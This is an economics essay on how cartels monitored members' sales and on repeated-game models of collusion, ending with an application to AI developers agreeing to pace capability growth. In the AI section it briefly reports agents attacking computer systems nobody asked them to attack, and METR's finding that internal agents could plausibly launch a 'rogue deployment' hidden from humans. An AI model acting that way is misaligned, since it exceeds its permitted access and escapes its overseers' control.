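ADM had taken the idea of monthly reports from the citric acid cartel. At meetings in 1992 and 1993, it told the lysine producers how makers of citric acid, which is used mainly in food and drink, tracked each other's sales. The citric acid cartel, the subject of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2002), ran from early 1991 to mid-1995. Its five members made about 60 percent of the world's citric acid.

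The members of the citric acid cartel set quotas as market shares, based on each firm's average sales over the previous three years. Haarmann and Reimer had 32 percent, ADM 26.3, Jungbunzlauer 23, Hoffmann-La Roche 13.7 and Cerestar 5. Because the quotas were shares rather than tonnages, the firms did not have to renegotiate them whenever demand grew, unlike the lysine producers.

Each month the firms reported their sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, who telephoned the combined figures back to them. Swiss accountants audited the reports, once a year according to ADM. A firm that sold more than its share in one year had to buy, the next year, from firms that had sold less than theirs. At a meeting in November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it seems to have done so. Harrington and Skrzypacz report that each firm's production stayed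 very close to the cartel's plan.

According to Levenstein and Suslow, the members' senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", decided the broad terms, and lower-ranking managers, called "sherpas", exchanged the monthly figures and added them up at the end of the year.

### Vitamins

The vitamin cartel was larger and ran for most of the 1990s. Hoffmann-La Roche was one of its leaders, and other members included the Japanese firms Takeda, Eisai and Daiichi. The European Commission (2003) found that the producers had used a series of agreements to fix prices and allocate sales quotas for about a dozen products, including vitamins A, C and E and several B vitamins.

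The members ran the cartel much as a company runs its divisions. In a speech, Griffin (2000), a senior antitrust official at the U.S. Justice Department, said that one member had called it "Vitamins, Inc." Once a year, marketing heads and product managers from each firm met for two or three days to agree on a "budget" of prices and sales volumes for the coming year. Division presidents met separately to review the past year's results, and lower-ranking managers met at least every quarter.

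In the vitamin B2 cartel, the firms used their quarterly meetings to compare market shares with quotas and adjust sales where necessary. Harrington and Skrzypacz list vitamins among the products whose cartels made firms compensate the others if they reported selling too much. According to Griffin, the members nearly always kept to their allotted shares over the decade. Hoffmann-La Roche continued to take part even while pleading guilty to its role in the citric acid cartel.

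### A compensation scheme over one year

In an invented example, firms A, B and C have quotas of 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tons. Customers buy 100,000 tons during the year, as the firms expected, but B secretly offers discounts and takes business from the other two.

| Firm | Quota | Sold by end of June | Sold in the year | Year-end purchases | Total after purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 23,000 | 46,000 | Sells 4,000 to B | 50,000 |
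| B | 30,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 | Buys 6,000 | 30,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | Sells 2,000 to B | 20,000 |

The June report shows that B has sold 3,000 tons more than half its annual quota. It could still correct this by selling only 12,000 tons in the second half of the year. Griffin says firms did adjust their sales when the reports showed that they did not match their quotas. In this example B does not adjust, so it has to buy 6,000 tons from A and C.

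Suppose the agreed price is $2,000 a ton, production costs $1,200 a ton, and B won its extra 6,000 tons of sales by charging $1,900. B made a profit of $700 a ton on those sales. It then buys the same amount from A and C at the agreed price of $2,000, though it could have made the product itself for $1,200, so it loses $800 a ton. Overall, B loses $100 a ton, or $600,000, by cheating. A and C earn $800 a ton on what they sell to B, the same as they would have earned from the customers they lost, so they have no need to start a price war.

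The result depends on the price of the year-end purchases. If B could buy from A and C at $1,500, it would lose only $300 a ton on the purchases and still gain $400 a ton by cheating. To remove the gain, the firms have to set the purchase price at least as high as the price B charged its extra customers.

Some cartels used cash payments instead of purchases between members. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country whose producers exceeded their quota paid $4 for each excess ton into a common fund, and a country below its quota received $2 for each ton it was short. An illegal cartel has a reason to prefer purchases, because a sale between two producers can look like ordinary trade.

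### Hiding sales from the cartel

The scheme also gives firms a reason to report less than they sold. If B reports 32,000 tons instead of 36,000, it has to buy only 2,000 tons and keeps its $700 profit on each of the 4,000 tons it hid. A and C are 6,000 tons short between them, but they can't be sure that B lied, because they would see the same reports if B had been honest and customers had bought 4,000 tons less.

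The lysine producers faced this problem because they did not know the exact size of their market. At the Irvine meeting, ADM and Ajinomoto discussed figures of 230,000 to 250,000 tons for the world market. The difference was larger than Cheil's whole quota, so a member could have hidden several thousand tons without making the total look implausible.

At least two of them did hide sales, according to Harrington and Skrzypacz. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other firms misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which collected the other firms' reports, concealed 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. This was about 4 percent of its 1994 quota, enough to matter but too little to undo the agreement. Ajinomoto had a plant in Thailand, and an internal memo contained the instruction "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business".

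Citric acid producers took a similar risk. Hoffmann-La Roche saw the other four firms' figures before adding its own, so it could have adjusted its report to fit. The Swiss auditors gave the other firms some protection against this, whereas the lysine producers had no comparable check that they all accepted.

An auditor also has to check for overstated sales. Although a firm has reason to understate its current sales when the cartel checks them against its quota, it has reason to overstate past sales that the cartel will use to set a new quota. Sewon demanded an audit of past sales. If Ajinomoto and Kyowa had overstated their 1992 sales, their claim to their large 1994 quotas would have been weaker.

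Not all members lied. When the Commission investigated the carbonless paper cartel, it compared the sales figures that members had exchanged at a meeting with their actual sales and found the figures accurate. Why a firm might report honestly when doing so can cost it money is a separate theoretical question.

Some of the evidence of cheating comes from firms that were trying to reduce their fines and so had an interest in making the cartel look ineffective. ADM gave the Commission a study portraying it as having secretly exceeded its agreed quantities, and Sewon said that it had consistently undercut the agreed prices. Cheil said that it had already decided to expand its capacity to 40,000 tons when it accepted a quota of 17,000. The Commission was not persuaded, partly because market shares had ended up so close to the quotas.

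### How common such monitoring was

Many other cartels used similar methods. Harrington and Skrzypacz list producers of copper plumbing tubes, graphite electrodes, plasterboard, zinc phosphate and the feed additive choline chloride among the cartels that compared reported sales with quotas. Some of these also had compensation schemes. Griffin told the lawyers that most cartels kept a "scoresheet" of monthly sales, but his examples were mainly the international cartels his department had recently prosecuted.

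Broader samples give a less clear picture. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed four studies of American price-fixing cases. Between 23 and 44 percent of the cases, depending on the study, involved a trade association, which could have collected figures for the members. Only one study reported policing, fines or audits, and it found them in 4 percent of cases. The real share may well have been higher, since a prosecutor who can prove an agreement to fix prices has little need to document how the members enforced it.

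In seven of their 19 industry case studies, including diamonds, potash and cement, cartels had sold through a joint sales agency. This is a stronger safeguard than sales reports, because a firm that does not sell its own product cannot secretly discount it. But a joint agency is also easier for antitrust authorities to detect, and Levenstein and Suslow suggest that illegal cartels turned to information exchange partly for this reason. Several European cartels had a Swiss company called Fides collect their figures. Members of the cartonboard cartel sent it reports on their orders, production, sales and use of capacity, and it sent back combined totals. A firm can work out its own market share from such totals, but not which rival has gained at its expense.

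Levenstein and Suslow conclude that successful cartels much prefer investing in monitoring to fighting price wars. American steel producers in the 1930s responded to unexpected falls in demand with only mild periods of increased competition. After bromine producers reached an international agreement, they usually dealt with violations by negotiating a side payment. Cheating ended only three of the cartel episodes in the case studies, less than a tenth. Outside competitors ended more than a third, and bargaining problems about a quarter.

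Studies that cover more cartels attribute between 24 and 59 percent of breakups to internal causes, but this category includes disagreements over matters such as market shares, so cheating alone could account for a smaller share. Sewon's demand for 50,000 tons would fall into this category, even though Sewon made it openly.

The threat of a price war still mattered in cartels that had sales reports. According to Griffin, members commonly retaliated against a cheat with temporary price cuts or extra sales, and sometimes the threat alone was enough. In the lysine cartel, the severe price wars came before the reporting system. Ajinomoto told the Commission that prices had fallen below cost in the first halves of 1992 and 1993, and that the cartel had worked systematically only from January 1994, when the monthly reports began.

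This fits the idea that monitoring replaced price wars, but other things changed at about the same time. Four of the five firms agreed on quotas in December 1993, a few weeks before they began to report their sales. In the summer of 1993, floods on the Mississippi had destroyed much of the American soybean crop. Soybean meal is a natural source of lysine, so the shortage allowed producers of synthetic lysine to charge more. Ajinomoto, like the other firms, also had a reason to tell the Commission that the cartel had been effective only briefly.

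It is also hard to tell how much monitoring helps a cartel last. One study in the survey found that cartels with agreed penalties for their own members lasted longer, and another found that cartels with a single sales agent were less likely to fail. But firms may build elaborate organizations mainly in industries where collusion is easy anyway, such as those with standardized products and steady demand.

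A more basic problem is that nobody has a random sample of cartels. Prosecutors chose many of the cases, and Levenstein and Suslow write that we don't know whether cartels that escape detection resemble those that are caught. Spreadsheets, auditors and quarterly meetings produce evidence, so cartels that use them may be easier to convict. Historians have a similar bias towards successful cartels, which leave more records. Firms that collude only by watching the market price, as in Green and Porter's model, might leave no records.

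Even the unusually good evidence on lysine came from an insider, the president of ADM's lysine division. He began working with the FBI in November 1992, more than a year before cartel members started sending in monthly reports, and was still attending their meetings in 1995.

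## Why a cartel member would report its sales truthfully

Underreporting cost the lysine producers nothing and reduced what they had to buy from each other at the end of the year. Some producers underreported, but the reports were still accurate enough for the cartel to work. Economists have proposed several reasons a firm might report honestly. In one theory, low reports make the cartel more likely to collapse. In another, the firms compare their reports, and a firm that has cheated doesn't know which figure will match the other firms' reports.

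### When firms disagree about what happened

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they all know when to start a price war. A firm that sees only its own sales doesn't know whether its rivals also had a bad month. If it started a price war, it would at first be the only firm cutting prices, so it would rather do nothing. Its rivals can then offer secret discounts without being punished.

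*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) showed that firms can overcome this confusion by telling each other what they have observed. This gives them a public record on which to base punishments. The paper's results are folk theorems, which concern very patient players.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that a player will not want to report something that triggers a sanction if the sanction also hurts that player. This is less of a problem with three or more players, because the group may be able to detect cheating without a report from every member. Compte also found that players can deter cheating with smaller losses if they wait before revealing what they have observed.

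### Why punishing everyone fails

Harrington and Skrzypacz first studied the simpler case in which every firm's sales are known but prices are secret. In their 2007 model, a fixed number of customers choose among the firms, partly at random, and small price differences have small effects on their choices. If all the firms change their prices by the same small amount, each firm's chance of winning a customer stays the same.

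Suppose there are two firms and two customers, and the firms start a price war whenever one of them wins both customers. At equal prices this happens half the time. If one firm cuts its price slightly and each customer then chooses it with 51 percent probability, the chance of a war rises to 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02 percent. A cut half as large gains half as many customers but raises the chance of a war by only a quarter as much. The gain from a small enough cut is therefore larger than the increase in expected punishment.

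Harrington and Skrzypacz proved that the same problem arises with any number of firms and customers, however patient the firms are. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid it because extra output always lowers the price.

The result depends on how customers respond to small price differences. If they all switch to the cheapest firm, however small the difference, a price cut always gives one firm the whole market. Two firms can then collude by threatening a permanent price war whenever one of them wins every customer, provided this seldom happens by chance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat works with three customers but not with two.

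The result also assumes that total demand does not depend on price. If demand responds slightly to price, the firms can collude slightly. Harrington and Skrzypacz thought that total demand for products such as lysine and vitamins responded very little to price, because these products make up a small part of the buyer's costs.

### A charge on every sale

The firms can instead collude by paying each other. In the 2007 model, each firm pays z for every unit it sells, and the other firms share the money equally. When a firm takes a sale from a rival, it pays z and also loses its share of what the rival would have paid. With n firms, this costs it a total of nz/(n − 1) per unit. The firms therefore set the same price as they would if they were competing with production costs higher by that amount.

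In an invented example, two firms produce at a cost of $1,200 a ton and share a market of 100 tons a month. If one firm's price is $100 lower than the other's, its share rises from 50 to 75 percent. Without an agreement, competition would bring the price down to $1,400. The firms agree to charge $2,000, and that each will pay the other $300 for every ton it sells.

| | Tons sold | Profit before payments | Net payment to rival | Profit after payments |
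|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges $2,000 | 50 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Cuts its price to $1,900 | 75 | $52,500 | $15,000 | $37,500 |

The payments turn the otherwise profitable price cut into a loss. They cancel out when both firms sell the same amount, so only a firm that sells more than its share makes a net payment. Real cartels have used similar compensation schemes. Harrington and Skrzypacz showed that sufficiently patient firms can sustain any price with such payments, but warned against taking that result literally because buyers would eventually respond to very high prices.

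### When only the firm knows its sales

In their 2011 model, each firm knows only its own price and sales. A period has five steps:

1. Each firm secretly sets its price.
2. Each firm learns its own sales.
3. The firms report their sales to each other at the same time.
4. Each firm makes a payment in proportion to the sales it reported, and the others see whether it has paid.
5. A public lottery determines whether the firms continue to collude or compete from then on. The chance of a breakdown depends on the total of the reports.

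If a firm fails to report or pay, collusion ends immediately.

If the firms knew the size of the market, they could easily detect false reports. In a market of 100 tons, reports that added up to 96 would prove that someone had lied, and the firms could threaten to stop colluding whenever the total was wrong. Harrington and Skrzypacz therefore assume that total demand varies and that nobody observes it.

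The temptation is then to report too little. In the example, a firm that hides one ton saves $300. To prevent this, the firms make a breakdown more likely when the total of the reports is lower. Let k be the increase in the chance of a breakdown for each ton missing from the total, L the value to a firm of continuing to collude, and δ the discount factor. Honest reporting requires

δkL ≥ z

Suppose the market varies evenly between 80 and 120 tons, and the discount factor is 0.99 a month. The chance of a breakdown is zero if the reports add up to 120 tons, and it rises by k for each ton below that. Collusion earns each firm an extra $30,000 a month on average. Since honest reports fall short of 120 by 20 tons on average, the value of continuing to collude is

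L = 30,000/(1 − 0.99 + 0.99 × 20k)

The condition then holds if k is at least 0.000126. In an average month, the chance of a breakdown is about 0.25 percent, and L is $2.4 million. At that minimum k, a firm that hides ten tons saves $3,000 but lowers its expected future profits by the same amount, because a breakdown becomes more likely. A slightly higher k makes lying unprofitable.

A firm might also overstate its sales to make a breakdown less likely. The cartel discourages this by making a breakdown more likely if the reports add up to more than the largest possible demand. It may also be able to ask for invoices, but these are less useful against a firm that understates its sales, because that firm can withhold some of them.

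### How steady demand has to be

As in Green and Porter's model, collusion breaks down by chance although nobody has cheated. In the example, the risk of a breakdown costs the firms 20 percent of what they gain from colluding. Greater patience does not reduce this percentage, because patient firms can make breakdowns rarer but lose more from each one.

More generally, let μ be average demand and M the highest possible demand. If the competitive price is always a fixed amount above cost, the firms lose a share (n − 1)(M − μ)/μ of the gain from collusion. The scheme works only if this share is below 1 and the firms are patient enough. The table gives the loss when demand varies evenly around its average.

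| Number of firms | Demand varies by up to 5% | Demand varies by up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 6 | 25% | Scheme fails |

Only unexpected changes in demand matter here, because the firms can adjust for trends and business cycles that they foresee. The figures that ADM and Ajinomoto discussed for the world lysine market were all within about 4 percent of their midpoint. If demand was no more uncertain than that, the condition would hold easily for five firms.

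The theory explains why cartels combine sales reports with payments between members, but there is much less evidence for the breakdown rule that is supposed to keep the reports honest. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that cartel members seldom seem to have discussed what would make them stop colluding. Even the International Steel Agreement did not specify what would happen if a country failed to pay. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members understood that implausible reports or missed payments put the cartel at risk.

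The rule is also hard to test against a cartel's history. The lysine producers exchanged monthly reports for only about 18 months. At the breakdown rate in the example, the chance of a breakdown in that time is less than 5 percent, so the absence of a price war after the reports began is weak evidence of whether the firms followed such a rule.

### Checking one report against another

Firms can also check their reports against each other. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, generalized their 2016 model of two firms that set prices secretly. The key assumption is that the firms' sales are more closely correlated when both keep to the agreement than when one secretly cuts its price.

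In the 2016 model, a firm that cuts its price knows less about its rival's sales than a firm that keeps to the agreed price, because customers' search costs vary at random. When both firms charge the same price, customers have little reason to switch, so both firms' sales rise and fall with the market. When one firm is cheaper, its gain depends on how many customers happen to shop around that month, so its own sales are a poorer guide to its rival's.

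In an invented example, two firms each have either a good or a bad month, and a good month brings 100 more profit than a bad one. If both charge the agreed price, good and bad months are equally likely, and each firm earns 10 on average after fixed costs. A firm that secretly cuts its price earns 11 on average and lowers its rival's chance of a good month from 50 to 48 percent, so the rival earns 8. If both charge the lower price, each earns 9. The discount factor is 0.9.

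A bad month is very weak evidence of cheating here. Awaya and Krishna measure the quality of monitoring by how much one firm's action can change the probabilities of what the others see, which is 0.02 in this case. They use this measure to calculate an upper limit on what firms can earn without communicating, whatever strategies they follow. The limit relies on the fact that, in any equilibrium, a firm cannot gain by cutting its price in every period.

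After a firm has cut its price for t months, the chance that its rival has noticed anything different is at most 0.02t. With later months weighted by the discount factor, the cuts therefore raise the share of time the rival charges the lower price by at most 0.02 × 0.9/0.1, or 18 percentage points. The firm loses 2 each time the rival charges that price, so it loses at most 0.36 per month on average. If the firm would otherwise charge the agreed price a share x of the time, always cutting its price gains it x before this loss. Cutting would be profitable if x were above 0.36, so x can be at most 0.36, and the two firms can earn an average of at most 9.36 each.

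Suppose two firms report their sales results to each other at the same time. If both charge the agreed price, their results match 95 percent of the time, but if one cuts its price, the results are unrelated. Whenever the reports differ, the firms hold a lottery with a 30 percent chance of a permanent price war.

A firm that has not cut its price has good reason to report truthfully. It makes no payment, so lying saves it nothing, and a lie would raise the chance of a mismatch between the two reports from 5 to 95 percent. A firm that has cut its price can only guess what the other will report. Its best option is to report a bad month, but the reports still differ 48 percent of the time. Cutting the price therefore raises the chance of a price war by 12.9 percentage points. A war costs the firm 7.9 in present value, so the expected loss is 1.02, slightly more than the gain of 1 from the price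 cut. The firms can therefore collude and earn 9.88 each on average, even though their reports cannot be verified and neither firm's sales alone reveal much.

The bound on collusion without communication is useful only if the firms are not too patient. In the example, it no longer rules out full collusion once the discount factor is above about 0.96. Awaya and Krishna also cite a 2015 proof by Takuo Sugaya that, in very general environments, sufficiently patient players can do without communication. They claim that communication allows some firms to collude more successfully at a given level of patience.

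### If the correlation changes

Comparing reports deters cheating only if a price cut lowers the correlation between the firms' sales enough. In the example, even if every mismatch set off a permanent price war, firms would still cheat unless the reports differed at least 21 percent of the time after a cut. A firm that could still predict its rival's sales nine times out of ten could cut its price and send a matching report that often.

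Honest reports also have to agree most of the time. If a new product or the loss of a large customer made them differ more than 18 percent of the time, false alarms would destroy too much of the value of colluding. The firms therefore need to know how closely their sales should match and to adjust the rule when the market changes.

Awaya and Krishna show with an example that communication does not help if the correlation between the firms' sales rises after a deviation. A firm can always add noise to make its report less like its rival's, but it cannot easily make the report more like its rival's without knowing what the rival saw.

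The order of the reports also matters, because a cheating firm that heard its rival's report first could match it. Comparing reports would therefore not have worked as a check on Hoffmann-La Roche, which reported last in the citric acid cartel.

### Payments when costs are secret

To set the right payments in Harrington and Skrzypacz's models, the cartel has to know its members' costs. Suppose one firm in the $2,000 example can really produce for $1,000 a ton instead of $1,200. With a payment of $300 a ton, its most profitable price is $1,900, so it would undercut the agreement.

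*Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) allows costs, prices and sales all to be secret. In its scheme, a firm is penalized when the others report low profits, so it cannot reduce its own penalty by understating its sales. In the example, cutting the price to $1,900 gains a firm that reported its cost honestly $12,500 but costs its rival $20,000, so the firm would not cut its price if it had to bear its rival's loss.

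Chan and Zhang's scheme adjusts the penalty only until the other firms reach a profit target. A secret price cut can therefore go unpunished when strong demand keeps rivals' profits above the target, but Chan and Zhang show that firms can still have enough reason to comply. The scheme also works when total demand varies a lot, a condition under which Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme can fail. If demand shocks are small, the cartel's profit is close to a monopolist's.

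Both schemes work only if firms are willing to make the payments. This is the easier part, because everyone can see whether a firm has paid. In the $2,000 example, a firm that sold all 120 tons in a strong month would owe $36,000, far less than the $2.4 million it would lose if collusion ended. But the payments may attract the authorities' attention. Harrington and Skrzypacz suggest that this may be why cartels settle up less often than they exchange reports, since some of the payments cancel out over time. Very patient firms could also replace money with changes in future market shares, at a small cost in profit.

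### What auditors can add

An outside auditor could make lying harder, so the cartel could rely less on the threat of a breakdown. But Harrington and Skrzypacz knew of no documented case in which a domestic American cartel had used one. Auditors can also miss sales that a firm deliberately hides, as Ajinomoto did. They are better at confirming that a sale took place than at proving there were no others, so an audit for overstated sales, like the one Sewon demanded, is easier than an audit for hidden ones. Harrington and Skrzypacz left open how a cartel should best combine reports with imperfect audits.

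Mouraviev (2006), in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, studied the opposite extreme, in which firms cannot falsify their reports. Two firms see a common market price and can meet to show each other their past output, but the authorities may discover the meeting and fine them. The firms weigh the expected fine against the profit they lose by not knowing each other's output. If the fine is not too large, meeting is most profitable for firms of intermediate patience.

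Very patient firms in this model do not need to meet, because they can deter all cheating by watching the price. The price is unusually informative because demand takes only two values, so most increases in output would lead to a price that could not occur if no firm cheated. A firm can hide its cheating only by producing just enough extra to make the price in a strong month match the price in a weak one, and even then its rival will detect it half the time. In Green and Porter's model, any price is possible whether or not a firm has cheated, so patient firms would still have a reason to meet.

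## AI developers who see only each other's released models

The companies that build the most capable AI models could also agree to limit how fast they improve their models, instead of how much they sell. Pacing means advancing AI capability no faster than safety work allows, and racing means advancing at full speed. A developer that secretly races while its rivals pace can expect a better product and more customers. AI developers have much patchier evidence about each other than the lysine producers did, who could compare monthly sales reports.

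### What a rival can see

A developer's most direct evidence about a rival is the rival's released model, which it can test like any other customer. Testing reveals only what the rival chose to release, and only after the release. The results are also becoming harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models and found that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

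A large data centre is difficult to hide, and its size puts a rough limit on the computing power its owner can use. But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. A developer that was honestly pacing might still build data centres to meet demand for its existing models.

Developers also learn about each other through hiring. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates name the practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Leaks about training runs have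 a similar weakness, since a rival can rarely check them, just as Stigler's sellers could not check a buyer's claim to have received a lower offer.

Outsiders rarely learn much about the models that a company uses internally but has not released. An exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

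According to METR's summary (*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, reposted by backlist), the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. A rival reading the report in May learned about the risks posed by models in use in February and March, but not how fast each company was training the next ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is closer to what a rival would want to know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a rival do the same. Cartels seldom had this problem. For example, learning how much lysine ADM had sold did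 not help Ajinomoto make it more cheaply.

Outside assessments can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

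### The 2026 debate on pacing

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

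In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called on the industry to slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within a year a more capable swarm might hijack computers across the internet and run them as a botnet.

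The September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly could look much like an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids.

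Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic should not be trusted to set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a shorter companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that bank supervision, Amodei's model for the evaluators, works only because governments can impose serious penalties.

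In his November sequel, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one, along with an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, a 14-day wait by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay by only two or three days. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the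 front to set a good example, because this encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

A rival would find such promises hard to check because it cannot see when Anthropic finished a model or when the model began to help with research. A late release might mean that Anthropic had waited, or that training had gone badly.

There is also no settled definition of pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. Amodei takes it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. This matters for enforcement because developers can't agree that a rival has broken a rule unless they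 agree on what the rule is.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows the level of capability that is currently safe. This safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

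A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. Development costs nothing. If the two firms start level and pace together along the threshold, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If they race together, their profits grow at rate α − β, which is faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they risk disaster. If the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, is constant above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing together when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β).

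A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gains more, because its capability pulls ahead and its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds even this level, neither firm wants to race, however the other would respond. Between the two levels, each firm would race if its rival never responded, so the rival's response has to deter it.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L. A firm's new capability stays internal for that long, and then the firm releases it and its rival sees it exactly. Capability affects profits and risk only after release. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, they use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. Their Proposition 4 has three cases:

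| Effective hazard | Can the firms keep pacing? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| At least (1 − g)(α − β), and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is no longer than L* |
| At least (1 − g)α | Yes, however long the lag |

In the middle case, each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races forever. Suppose one firm starts racing. Its rival sees the first result after a delay of L and starts racing too, but the rival's faster progress reaches the market only after another L. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for as long as both race.

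The value of cheating in this way, per unit of initial profit, is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

Here r is the discount rate and Λ(s) is the disaster risk accumulated by time s. The first term covers the time before the rival's faster models reach the market, and the second covers the time after. Pacing forever is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest lag that sustains pacing, L*, satisfies B(L*) = P.

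### How long a lag pacing can survive

If the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, the formula simplifies to

B(L) = 1/a − (1/a − 1/b)e^(−aL), where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ

A firm that cheats by racing earns 1/b if its rival responds at once and 1/a if its rival never responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the closer the firm's payoff is to 1/a.

The following example uses Fudenberg and Koh's formula, but they do not report this result. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and pacing is worth 0.400.

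| Hazard | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if the rival never responds | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.387 if the lag is 0.1 time units, so both firms pace. If the lag is 0.3, racing is worth 0.411 and the agreement fails. The agreement can survive longer lags when the technology is more dangerous, because the cheating firm also risks disaster.

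These lags cannot be read as fractions of a year. With a discount rate of 3, a firm values profit one time unit away at only 5 percent of profit today, which would be implausibly low if the unit were a year. When firms are more patient, with a discount rate of 1.5 and a hazard of 0.7, the longest lag rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

The example also shows that the firms' own losses reflect little of the danger. At a hazard of 0.7, a race has a 50 percent chance of causing disaster within one time unit. Yet a firm's value falls by only about 7 percent, from 0.400 to 0.370, when both firms race instead of pacing. The firms in the model care only about their own discounted profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

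The version with a lag assumes that unreleased models pose no risk, which fits the METR report poorly because METR was worried about agents that companies were already using internally. If internal models are dangerous, a cheating firm faces the risk before it earns anything from its extra capability, so it has less reason to cheat. But if it cheats anyway, it exposes its rival to a danger that the rival can't see.

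Even a very short lag doesn't guarantee that firms will pace, because both firms racing from the start is also an equilibrium for every positive lag. A firm that slows down alone loses profit without making anyone safer, since its rival keeps advancing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress early, for example through embedded evaluators.

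### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers how two firms that are already racing might stop. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. The risk comes from developing new technology, not from using it, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. At that point, a firm's profit growth from continuing no longer makes up for the risk, even if its rival's technology stays where it is. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

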